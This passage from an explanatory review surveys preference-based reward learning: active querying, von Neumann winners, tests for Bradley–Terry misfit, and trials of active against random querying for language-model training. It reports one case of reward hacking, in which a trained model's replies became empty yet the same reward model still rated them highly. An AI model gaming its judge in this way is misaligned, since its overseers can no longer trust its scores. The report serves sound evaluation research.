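Reply B for prompt 1 has the widest interval but can't be the best, so the learner ignores it. It chooses prompt 2 and compares reply A with a randomly chosen reply. After the last question, it selects for each prompt the reply that had the highest lower limit at any point.

Mehta and colleagues prove that if the reward function is linear in d features, the policy's shortfall in its worst context shrinks at least as fast as d ln(T)/√T, up to constants. They assume that preferences come from a reward function through a known kind of link, and that the rewards and Borda scores are smooth.

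The method should still work when preferences are circular, although the researchers neither claim nor test this. Because the opponent is random, each answer is an unbiased estimate of the chosen option's Borda score, which exists even if there is no reward function. Asking about one option more often does not change what the learner is estimating, whereas it could in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The Borda score's drawbacks remain, such as its sensitivity to copies of an option.

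AE-Borda has no such protection against a wrong function class. In the chatbot example, suppose it assumes that each style's Borda score is a linear function of the user's experience. A fitted line is always most uncertain at one end, so while the fit puts A clearly ahead in every group, the learner will keep asking beginners and experts. Its only evidence about intermediate users will be its early random questions, and the fitted score for A will drift towards 80% in all three groups. With a more flexible function, the learner would remain uncertain about the middle group and ask about it. Random opponents can't correct this error because it comes from the choice of contexts.

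The first experiments were simulations with a one-dimensional context and a one-dimensional option. Mehta and colleagues generated ten random reward functions and drew answers from the Bradley–Terry formula. Each run had 25 random comparisons followed by 475 chosen by the method being tested. AE-Borda had lower median and worst-case regret than choosing everything at random or choosing only the option actively. This supports choosing contexts actively, but only when preferences come from a reward function.

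The researchers had to change the method for language models. A reply drawn uniformly from all possible strings would be gibberish, so they drew the opposing replies from the model itself. They trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so the argument about circular preferences doesn't apply to this version.

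The paper's 2025 revision tests it on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, which are small and old by current standards. GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences and GPT-4o judged the replies. Later in training, models trained with active selection usually had a higher win rate against the original model than those trained with random selection. The researchers describe these results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they had the resources for only a few runs.

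One test used questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with training preferences that ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The actively trained model declined to answer more often when it would have been wrong, but models trained with either method rarely declined.

### Training language models towards a von Neumann winner

The von Neumann winner was later taken up in the training of language models. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea from Dudík and colleagues to Munos and colleagues, who in 2023 named it Nash learning from human feedback. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. When both players use the same strategy at an equilibrium of the game between two policies, that strategy is a von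 Neumann winner.

A language model gives every possible reply a probability, so a single model can serve as the random mixture. Developers also want to keep it close to a reference model that writes fluently, so they subtract a penalty from each player's win rate. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

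Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, and people prefer A to B 70% of the time. Without a penalty, the von Neumann winner always gives A. With the penalty, the odds of giving A are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(0.2/β).

| β | Reference model gives A | Trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 7% |

In the last row, the trained model would lose to A 69% of the time. The penalised winner can therefore be much worse than an ordinary winner if the reference model rarely produces the better reply.

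The simplest training method is self-play. The current model writes two replies to a prompt, a judge picks one, and training makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, with a correction for the penalty. The method does not search for the most informative question, and it needs no reward function.

Tiapkin and colleagues show that this method is essentially the same as the existing method Online IPO. They prove that it converges if the network meets certain conditions and the penalty is strong enough. With a weak penalty, training may become unstable because the opponent changes whenever the model does. Their method, Nash Prox, adds a second penalty that keeps the model close to a running average of its own recent versions, so the theory no longer requires a strong penalty towards the reference model. The theory still includes an error term for whatever the network can't represent,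 so a wrong function class remains a problem here too.

The first test of Nash Prox used a simulated game that no Bradley–Terry model can describe. On average over 25 runs, Nash Prox came closer to the penalised von Neumann winner than four other methods did. Online DPO, which assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, diverged.

They also trained Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, with another model as the judge. A larger model then compared the results on new prompts. The table shows how often the method on the left won. The starting model had been trained on example replies but not on preferences.

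| Method | Against the starting model | Against Online DPO | Against Online IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3% | – | 52.8% |
| Online IPO | 93.6% | 47.2% | – |
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 53.4% | 56.3% |

Nash Prox won every comparison, but this is weak evidence for targeting the von Neumann winner. Online IPO has the same target but lost narrowly to Online DPO, which has a different one. Tiapkin and colleagues say the main difference between Nash Prox and Online IPO is the extra penalty, so more stable training may explain the improvement. They left out two other Nash methods because each configuration would have taken about 1,000 hours of processor time. No people judged the replies. The experiment also did not measure how often the judges' preferences formed cycles, the case in which a von Neumann winner should matter most.

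According to Tiapkin and colleagues, some extensions of the approach seek the von Neumann winner without a penalty. Shani and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to conversations with several turns. Two other papers from 2025 let one player commit to a policy before the other responds, which makes the game asymmetric.

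## Testing the reward function and repairing it

A developer can test a reward function by comparing its predictions with answers to questions that the learner did not choose. Some checks need only a few dozen extra answers. It makes sense to first check for any misfit, then look for where it occurs, and only then test whether a Bradley–Terry model could fit the answers under any reward function.

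### Reserve some random comparisons

Before active querying begins, the developer sets aside part of the query budget for randomly drawn comparisons to test the reward function. The learner doesn't use the answers to these comparisons to fit the reward function or to choose questions. Holding back some of the actively chosen questions instead would not work, because they cover only the cases the learner selected.

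In the earlier chatbot example, such answers would come only from beginners and experts. They would match the D-optimal learner's prediction that everyone prefers style A 80% of the time. Suppose the developer instead asks 120 random users, 40 from each group.

| Group | Predicted wins for A | Typical result | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 32 | 12 | −7.9 |
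| Experts | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Everyone | 96 | 76 | −4.6 |

Here, the total alone is enough to detect the problem. If only one user in 100 were intermediate, the total would not be enough, because 120 random questions would cover about one such user. A developer who cares about a small group therefore has to reserve questions for it.

The comparison should use predicted probabilities as well as predicted winners. If people prefer one option 90% of the time and the model predicts 60%, its predicted winner is right, but the probability would still mislead a learner that chooses questions by their uncertainty.

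### Look for misfit by region

The developer then sorts the reserved comparisons into groups and repeats the calculation for each. The standard error of the number of wins in a group is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over its comparisons, where p is the predicted chance of a win. Misfit that varies with the prompt's topic suggests a missing feature or interaction, while misfit that varies with the size of the predicted reward gap suggests a wrong link function. If the misfit varies between annotators, the data probably combine people who disagree.

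With 20 groups, there is a 61% chance that at least one will be more than two standard errors off even if the model is correct. A threshold of three standard errors reduces this to about 5%. Small errors take many answers to detect. When win rates are near 50%, a 20-point error reaches three standard errors after about 56 answers in a group, and a 5-point error after 900.

### The cycle test

Misfit may mean only that the reward function is poorly fitted or lacks a feature. To find out whether any Bradley–Terry rewards could match a set of options, the developer can compare three of them with one another in the same context. As explained earlier, Bradley–Terry requires the log-odds around this loop to add up to zero:

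log-odds(A beats B) + log-odds(B beats C) + log-odds(C beats A) = 0

In the A, B, C table, the three win rates are 60%, 90% and 40%, which gives

0.41 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 2.20

Real estimates are noisy, so the sum will rarely be exactly zero. The variance of an estimated log-odds is about 1/(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of answers. With 50 answers per pair, the variances are 0.083, 0.222 and 0.083, so the standard error of the sum is √0.389, or about 0.62. If the observed win rates match the true ones, the sum is 3.5 standard errors from zero, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 2,300 tests. With 15 answers per pair, the standard error would be 1.14, so the result would be inconclusive.

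The sum can be large even when preferences are not circular. Majorities in this table rank A above B above C. The order is also clear in the earlier example where half the annotators toss a coin, since the better option in each pair wins 75% of the time, yet the sum is 1.10. The test therefore detects a departure from Bradley–Terry but not its cause.

The test also needs closed loops. A dataset with one pair of replies per prompt contains none, so the developer has to pay for extra comparisons to create them. Comparing every pair among ten options gives 36 independent loops, and testing each one separately would again produce false alarms.

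### One test for many options

Makur and Singh combine all the loops into one minimax test, so called because they judge it by its error rate in the hardest case. The test uses an imaginary walker who moves between options. At each step, the walker considers a random rival and moves to it with the probability that the rival beats the current option. An option's strength is the share of time the walker spends there.

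If Bradley–Terry holds, the walker moves between any two options equally often in each direction, and the ratio of their strengths is the odds that the first beats the second. In the A, B, C table, the strengths are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7.

| Pair | Chance the first option wins, from the strengths | True chance | Gap × sum of the two strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 60% | 0.086 |
| A against C | 75% | 60% | −0.086 |
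| B against C | 75% | 90% | 0.086 |

The last column has the same size in every row because it measures a steady flow around the loop. The test squares these quantities, corrects for the noise in the win rates and adds them up. A total above a threshold counts as evidence against Bradley–Terry.

Suppose there are n options and k answers for each pair. Makur and Singh prove that the test can detect a typical error in the win rates on the order of 1/√(nk), and that no test can do better by more than a constant factor when people have compared every pair. With 100 options and ten answers per pair, 1/√(nk) is about 3 percentage points, though the unknown constant could make the real figure quite different. Doubling the number of options lowers the detectable error as much as doubling the answers per pair.

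The guarantee assumes that the developer chose the pairs without looking at the answers. Actively chosen comparisons break this assumption, which is another reason to reserve random ones. The test also can't detect a departure on pairs that nobody has compared.

The theory doesn't give a usable threshold, so Makur and Singh suggest estimating one by shuffling the data. Under Bradley–Terry, a loop of results is as likely as its reverse. The table breaks this rule, because the chance that C beats A, B beats C and A beats B is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.216, nine times the chance of the three opposite results (0.024). The procedure repeatedly finds such loops and reverses them, which gradually makes the data look as if they came from a Bradley–Terry model. The developer recalculates the statistic after each round of shuffling and uses the 95th percentile of these values as the threshold. In simulations,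 this threshold was close to the one calculated from data generated by random Bradley–Terry models.

Makur and Singh applied the test to sports results. Results from eight cricket teams between 1999 and 2017 failed it over most of the periods examined, partly because teams win more often at home. American football results fitted better over a few recent seasons but failed over longer periods, probably because the teams changed. Similarly, annotators may favour whichever reply appears first, and their tastes may drift. Either effect could make preference data fail the test even if people's underlying preferences have an order.

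### How small a departure can reverse a ranking

Makur and Singh also construct a case in which the walker's strengths and the Borda scores rank two options differently. With 100 options, it looks like this:

- Option 1 loses to 50 of the others 58% of the time, and ties with the rest.
- Option 2 loses to eight of those 50 almost every time, and ties with everything else.
- All the remaining options tie with one another.

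Option 2 has the higher Borda score, but option 1 has the higher strength. The win rates are only about 2 percentage points (root mean square over the whole table) from a Bradley–Terry model in which every pair ties. As the number of options n grows, the smallest departure from the model that the test can detect shrinks as 1/√n when k is fixed, but the departure needed for such a reversal also shrinks as 1/√n.

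The example is less alarming than it sounds, because the two options' average win rates differ by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Refitting the rewards with different weights on the pairs is a more useful test of whether a departure matters. In the A, B, C table, refitting can change the winner. If the same option wins under every plausible set of weights, the developer may be able to accept a failed test.

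### When no candidate function explains the person

Bobu and colleagues looked for misspecification using the demonstrations and physical corrections a person gives a robot. Their robot estimates how well its best candidate reward function explains each one, and learns less from those that no candidate explains well. For example, if someone pushes its arm towards the table and it has no feature for distance to the table, the robot avoids drawing confident conclusions from the push. It still has to get the missing feature some other way.

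A single comparison contains much less information than a push, and one surprising answer could be a mistake, so the learner has to look for a pattern. A simple way is to show pairs of movements that are identical on every feature the learner knows. If its model is right, the person should choose each option about half the time. If they pick the movement closer to the table 18 times out of 20, the learner should suspect a missing feature, because a split that uneven would happen by chance in only about one of every 2,500 sets of 20 comparisons. A learner that chooses questions by information gain would never ask these, because every candidate reward function predicts 50% for them.

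A related fault occurs when the robot has the right feature but its teacher paid little attention to it. *Asking Smarter Questions*, from October 2026, begins with a diagnosis of the person's demonstrations. An existing method marks some features as well taught and others as neglected, and a language model marks features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then does three things:

1. It keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero.
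2. It chooses comparisons by information gain, which now favours movements that differ in the neglected features.
3. It tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on those.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, the first two steps raised the true reward of the movements the robot rated highest by an average of 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with standard active querying. In a study with 12 participants, the revised starting estimates and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. Participants also found questions with explanations easier to answer.

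The study gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so it did not test what happens when the diagnosis is wrong. In the simulations, the robot sometimes marked a well-taught feature as neglected and had to learn its weight again. When explanations led people to consider only the neglected feature, their answers did not show how to balance it against the others, and in some settings performance peaked early and then fell. The method can choose only among features the robot already has, so it would not supply the missing feature, distance to the table.

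### Matching the repair to the fault

| Fault | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The questions don't reflect how people will use the system | Reweight the answers | Pairs and contexts that nobody asked about |
| The query mix decides the ranking | Estimate win rates first, then project them with fixed weights | Pairs whose result no reward function matches |
| Wrong link function | Learn the link | Win rates that don't follow a single scale |
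| Interactions and curves | Use a neural reward function | Circular preferences |
| A missing feature | Add it | Facts that nobody recorded |

The developer can reweight the comparisons, giving each one a weight equal to its pair's intended share of the data divided by the pair's actual share, as Sugiyama did with measurements. Suppose a learner has collected 1,000 answers about A against B and 100 about each of the other two pairs. To treat the pairs equally, the developer gives each answer about A against B a weight of 0.4 and every other answer a weight of 4. B then has the highest fitted reward again, as it would if the learner had queried the pairs equally.

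This wastes a good deal of data. By a common rule of thumb, the 1,200 weighted answers are about as informative as 430 with equal weights. The loss is worse when some questions were very unlikely to be asked. Drawing one question in ten uniformly from all the candidates limits this loss, because no weight for a uniform target can then exceed 10. The R-IDeA rule takes the target distribution into account earlier, when choosing the questions.

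**Projection with fixed weights.** As described earlier, Roy and colleagues stop the query mix from changing the winner by estimating win rates before they fit the rewards. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, do the same when they rank language models, but estimate win rates for each prompt and turn them into scores with a fixed formula. For their Bradley–Terry score, an option's reward is the sum of its log-odds against all the others, divided by the number of options. In the A, B, C table this gives

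A: (0.41 + 0.41)/3 = 0.27

B: (−0.41 + 2.20)/3 = 0.60

C: (−0.41 − 2.20)/3 = −0.87

B comes first regardless of how the learner divided its questions among the pairs, provided it asked about each pair often enough. The formula divides the cycle sum of 2.20 equally among the three pairs, so each fitted log-odds is still wrong by 0.73. The rewards predict that B beats A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

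The same estimated win rates can also give other scores, such as rank centrality. This score uses a random walk that moves at every step from its current option to a rival, choosing each rival with probability proportional to how often it beats the current option. An option's score is the share of time the walk spends there.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Bradley–Terry projection | 0.27 | 0.60 | −0.87 |
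| Rank centrality | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Rank centrality puts A first, while the slower random walk in Makur and Singh's test gives A and B equal strengths, so someone still has to choose which score to use.

Frauen and colleagues also want to use inexpensive predictions from a language-model judge without inheriting its bias. For a single win rate, they check the judge against people on some of the prompts and subtract its average error. If the judge's predictions give an option a 70% win rate, but people choose it 10 points less often than predicted on the checked prompts, the estimate becomes 60%. The more general version produces confidence intervals even when a flexible machine-learning model supplies the win rates. Every pair must have some chance of receiving a human answer in every context. The theory also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution,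 so it doesn't cover a learner that keeps changing its query rule in response to the answers.

*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) keeps one reward per option but learns the link function, which turns reward gaps into win rates. The method first fits the rewards using the logistic function. It then sorts the pairs by reward gap and fits a curve that never falls as the gap grows. For example, if the observed win rates at three increasing gaps are 60%, 75% and 70%, with one pair at each gap, the curve gives 60%, 72.5% and 72.5%. The method refits the rewards with the new curve and repeats. The fit to the training data never gets worse, but the method may stop before reaching the best fit.

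This can repair the example of the annotators who toss coins, because a curve that gives 75% for all three gaps fits every pair exactly. It can't repair the A, B, C table, where A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Since A beats B and B beats C, A's reward would have to be further above C's than B's is, so a rising curve would make A at least as likely as B to beat C. Yamasaki reports better predictions and rankings on simulated data and on football, baseball and tennis results, but did not test the method on people's preferences.

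A linear reward function can't represent a preference that first rises and then falls with a feature. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network instead. In each round, the learner picks the option with the highest estimated reward. It then picks an opponent with the highest sum of estimated reward and uncertainty about the difference in reward between the two. Another version picks the opponent partly at random.

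Regret is at most on the order of d̃√T, ignoring the link function's slope, some other constants and logarithmic factors. The effective dimension d̃ measures how complicated the problem is for the network. Average regret shrinks towards zero only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T. The proof needs a very wide network, but the experiments used two layers of 50 units.

Verma and colleagues compared their learners with linear ones on two artificial reward functions, a square and a cosine. The linear learners' regret kept growing in proportion to time. Both functions are especially hard for a linear model because they give x and −x the same reward, and the features were spread evenly around zero. The best linear fit is therefore almost flat and can't be used to tell which option is better. Their learners would have a smaller advantage if the reward curved only slightly. The simulated answers also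 followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so the experiments did not test what happens when the link function is wrong.

However flexible the network is, it can't represent circular preferences, because it is still a reward function. A network that takes both options as input and predicts the win rate directly, as the functions in MinMaxDB's class do, can represent them. Flexibility also can't replace missing data. A network trained only on beginners and experts could predict almost anything for intermediate users.

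**Added features.** In the chatbot example, adding x² would correct the fit and also change who is asked. A D-optimal design for the larger model would divide the questions equally among beginners, intermediate users and experts, instead of skipping the middle group. But the developer can only add features that someone has recorded. If two groups of users disagree and nothing in the data distinguishes them, no function of the existing features will separate their preferences.

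### Tolerating a bounded error

Sometimes the developer can accept a reward function that is slightly wrong. Suppose the best linear function is within ε of the true reward for every option in every context. Two options with the same fitted reward may then differ by up to 2ε in true reward. A learner that relies on the linear function could choose the worse one in every round, so its regret could grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

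For linear bandits that observe numerical rewards, the standard guarantee has the form

d√T + ε√d T

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With ten features and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal after 100,000 rounds. After ten million rounds, the first is about 32,000 and the second about 316,000. More data improves the linear fit, but doesn't reduce the error that comes from using a linear function.

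The linear term becomes negligible if ε shrinks quickly enough as T grows. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) studies contexts that depend on earlier ones, such as a user's changing interests. Its method simplifies the problem by averaging over contexts, which introduces an error, and then delays each update so that the influence of earlier contexts fades. The remaining error falls faster than 1/T, so its total effect vanishes as T grows. An algorithm that eliminates weak options can allow for the error by requiring a larger gap before it drops one.

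Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study a learner that is penalized for moving away from a reference policy, as in the training of language models. They define the error ζ as the largest mistake that the best function in the class makes over all contexts and options. They compare the learner with the best policy under the true reward, even though the class doesn't contain that reward.

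The penalty can reduce the loss from small errors. If the learner has found the best function in the class and follows the policy that is optimal for it, a short calculation shows that it loses at most ζ²/(2β) per round, where β is the size of the penalty. With ζ = 0.1 and β = 0.1 this is 0.05, while a learner without a penalty could lose 0.2. However, the loss includes the penalty, so a small loss does not by itself mean that people will like the replies.

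Hong and colleagues' guarantees include a term for the error, but the algorithm needs to know the size of the error in advance because it adds this to its uncertainty bonuses. Their result for tasks with several steps also assumes that the confidence intervals have the required properties. The learner observes numerical rewards, so these results do not apply directly to comparisons.

For comparisons, the cycle test gives a lower limit on the error. If the log-odds around a cycle of three pairs sum to 2.20, any reward function under a logistic link must be wrong by at least 0.73 in log-odds on at least one pair, which is not a small error. A sum near zero would not prove that the error is small, since the largest mistakes could be in contexts the test didn't cover.

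### Corrupted answers are a different problem

Corrupted answers can produce the same misfit as a wrong model, for example when annotators click without reading or an attacker reverses answers. A wrong model makes the same mistake each time the same question comes up, but an attacker can usually change only a limited number of answers.

A duelling bandit can tolerate an attacker who reverses people's answers if the total number of reversals has a known limit, C. After people have compared two options n times, the attacker can have shifted the observed win rate by at most C/n, so the learner widens its confidence interval by that amount. With C = 50, this adds 10 percentage points after 500 duels and 1 point after 5,000. The attack delays learning, but the learner will eventually identify the better option if it truly wins 60% of the time. A model with a fixed error is like an attacker whose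 limit grows with every round, so a margin wide enough to allow for it would never shrink.

Confusing a wrong model with corrupted answers can make matters worse. A learner designed to resist corruption may give less weight to answers that its model predicts poorly. In the chatbot example, those answers come from intermediate users and are the only evidence that the straight line is wrong. Before discounting them, the developer can ask new annotators from the same group the same questions. If the new answers agree with the old ones, the model probably needs repair. If the poorly predicted answers came from only a few accounts and nobody else repeats them, removing those accounts is more sensible. This check will not expose an attacker who also controls the new annotators.

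## Measuring active querying against random querying

Active querying takes more computing than random querying, so it's worth using only if it saves enough answers. Researchers have often compared the two. In some trials active querying halved the number of answers needed, but in others random pairs did as well or better. Some of this conflict comes from how the researchers set up their trials.

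### What a fair trial needs

The active and random learners should get the same number of answers and differ only in how they choose questions. Asghari and colleagues needed about a tenth as many answers as a conventional system, but that system drew all its replies from the untrained starting model. Their better control for the query rule was a learner that kept updating, wrote sixteen replies to each prompt and sent a random two to the rater. Their active learner sent the two replies whose predicted result varied most across an ensemble. It did better than the control, but the paper shows this only as a gap between two curves, which the tenfold figure doesn't measure.

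The count of answers should include any used to tune the query rule, since random querying needs no such tuning. If the annotators are human, the comparison should also include their time, because close calls may take longer to judge than obvious ones.

Like the reserved comparisons described earlier, the test questions should come from the intended use and not from the query rule. Questions chosen by the query rule can hide a learner's mistakes, but they can also make a learner look worse than it is. A learner that seeks out close contests would score poorly on the questions it chose, because nobody can reliably predict a contest that is truly 50–50.

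The judge should be separate from the labeller, or a learner can get credit for exploiting the labeller's mistakes. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small language model, Gemma-2B, was trained using a reward model called Beaver both to label the training pairs and to score the result. After 500 training steps, all 16 sampled replies were empty, down from an average of 206 characters, yet Beaver rated the trained model above the original more than 70% of the time.

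A trial also needs several runs with different random seeds. If each method's win rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across runs, the difference between two methods' averages over three runs each has a standard error of about 2.4 points. A gap of 4 points could easily be chance.

Finally, the trial should report computing time. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the saved answers cost more than they were worth.

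### Random pairs in online DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Mehta and colleagues also used, makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the other one. In online DPO, the replies come from the model as it currently stands. The model's own probabilities imply a reward for each reply:

r(x, y) = β log(probability of y under the current model / probability of y under the reference model)

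Oh and colleagues compared random and active selection in online DPO, using four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labels came from three reward models and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and each combination had three runs. Their active rule has two steps:

1. Keep the prompts for which the model's replies are least predictable.
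2. Among those, choose the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward.

The second step picks the pairs whose winner the model is most confident about, which is the reverse of the nearest-to-50% rule. The researchers base their rule on a 2024 method by Muldrew and colleagues, which *CoAct* describes as picking the least certain pairs. The trial therefore provides little evidence about near-ties, ensemble disagreement or expected information gain.

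The researchers found no consistent gain from active selection. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows win rates against the starting model for those six.

| Task | Model trained | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
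| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

The same judge labelled the pairs and scored the models, so random selection's lead could be partly due to its models exploiting the judge better. To check for this, the researchers also measured accuracy on seven general benchmarks. In the three harmlessness rows, the actively trained models scored 0.2 to 1.1 points higher on these benchmarks.

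Active selection had a clearer benefit for Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With Beaver as judge, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, while active selection left it unchanged. With another reward model, DeBERTa, as judge, accuracy fell by 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 points under active selection. The Beaver average has a standard deviation of 15.9 points, which is what one collapse of about 28 points and two normal runs would produce. If every run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing, all three runs would avoid collapse 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence that active selection prevents collapses. On general instructions, with the reward model Skywork as judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average under both methods. With DeBERTa as judge on the same task, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points under active selection and none under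 random selection.

Each cycle, which includes writing the replies, choosing the pairs and updating the model, took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. The extra three minutes of processor time might be worthwhile if active selection reduced the number of labels an expert had to provide, but here it did not.

### Choosing among replies from thirty models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* tested more rules on a more varied set of replies. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight language models from 12 families wrote replies. Each query rule picked two replies, and a large language model chose the better one. The researchers used each rule's dataset to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. They tested the DPO models on four benchmarks and the reward models on a fifth, so the scores did not simply reproduce the labelling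 model's choices.

The table shows the gain over the starting model in percentage points. The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for reward models as noise.

| Rule | Pair it picks | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two replies | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose result is most uncertain | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Two replies that may each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
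| MaxMinLCB | A strong reply and its hardest challenger | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | A probably good reply and a probably bad one | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | Replies from a large and a small Qwen model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

InfoMax, Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on duelling bandits, and all three did worse than random pairs for DPO. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB found good replies, as designed, but often paired two strong ones, which gave DPO little contrast to learn from. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the paper's own rules, are designed to select pairs of replies that differ widely in quality. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 random ones.

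Even a comparison with a predictable result can be useful training for DPO, because DPO uses the two replies themselves as examples of what to write and what to avoid. This seems to contradict the theory of information gain, in which the learner gains very little from a question with a predictable answer, but that theory is about learning a reward function.

DeltaQwen needs no labels because it always compares a 32-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one from the same family and assumes that the larger model's reply is better. It had the highest DPO gain but by far the lowest reward-model gain. A trial that compared an active rule only with random pairs would miss such a label-free alternative.

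Random pairs also did much better relative to the other rules when the researchers replaced DPO with two similar training methods, but only with a lot of data. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best.

Oh and colleagues' rule also favoured large predicted gaps, but without success. The candidates may explain the difference. A large predicted gap probably reflects a real difference in quality when 30 models of very different ability answer a prompt, but much of it may be noise when one model writes all the replies.

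### Savings from the model's own labels

An earlier result looked much better for active querying. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a public dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. Their method, ADPO, uses the stored label only when the gap in implied reward is below a threshold. (One formula in the paper reverses this condition, but the text and results agree with the description here.) With a threshold of 1.5, the learner queries a label only when it gives the more likely winner less than an 82% chance. For every other pair, it trains on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label, instead.

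| Method | Labels used | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Ordinary DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

ADPO scored higher than ordinary DPO with about half the labels. The last row suggests that the choice of questions was not the reason, because without pseudo-labels ADPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO stopped after 35,700 labels. The scores have no error bars, and the gain came mostly from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averaged 61.7 and ordinary DPO 62.0.

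Pseudo-labels are risky because, where the model is confident but wrong, the learner trains on the model's error instead of requesting the true answer. Ji and colleagues prove that a related algorithm for linear rewards needs on the order of d²/Δ² questions, where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and any worse one. Unlike AURORA's limit, this doesn't grow with the number of options. The proof assumes that the linear model is correct and that the algorithm is given Δ in advance, and it doesn't cover ADPO.

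*AERO*, from November 2026, divides the labelling in a similar way. An ensemble of reward models sends prompts on which its members disagree to the labeller and labels many of the others itself. The paper reports better sample efficiency than strong competing methods for models with one to eight billion parameters. As with ADPO, a fair test of the choice of questions alone would have to give random querying the same supply of synthetic labels.

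### Simulated users and hidden scores

In simulations, researchers can compare a learner's estimates with the true preferences, which they can't do in real trials. Park and Collins simulated users of assistive robots and counted how many questions each querying rule needed before the learner predicted 90% of preferences correctly. Random querying needed 958, expected information gain 563, and their own rule, Boundary Lookahead, 413.

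Unlike information gain, Boundary Lookahead scores a question by how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about a set of other comparisons that are still hard to predict. It also accounts for the robot's uncertainty about how its settings will affect the person. At two minutes per question, the saving over random querying is about 18 hours per user, although 413 questions would still take nearly 14 hours.

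These numbers depend on the mix of easy and hard pairs in the test. Park and Collins gave equal weight to four levels of difficulty, so close contests made up a fixed share. On easier pairs, Boundary Lookahead reached 90% accuracy after only about 50 questions. On the easiest level, information gain did worse than random querying. The linear model discussed earlier, which could not express the users' rewards, never reached 90% on the full test, even with Boundary Lookahead.

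Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, report a larger saving. They gave 100 simulated items hidden scores and measured how well each method's estimates correlated with those scores. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, works in rounds like a chess tournament and pairs items whose predicted result is near 50%. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing with a Bradley–Terry fit did better only with more than 17,500.

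Better questions are unlikely to explain a sevenfold saving. By a rough calculation, with the spread of scores in this trial, a comparison between evenly matched items provides at most about one and a half times as much Fisher information as a random one. The methods also differed in how they turned answers into scores, so the trial changed two things at once. It averaged results over 100 random seeds but included no contexts or real annotators.

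In a smaller test, *LEMUR* (2026) trained simulated robots on preferences between short stretches of movement. Choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed gave a modest gain over choosing pairs at random. The length of the stretches mattered more than which ones the learner chose.

### Routing prompts to language models

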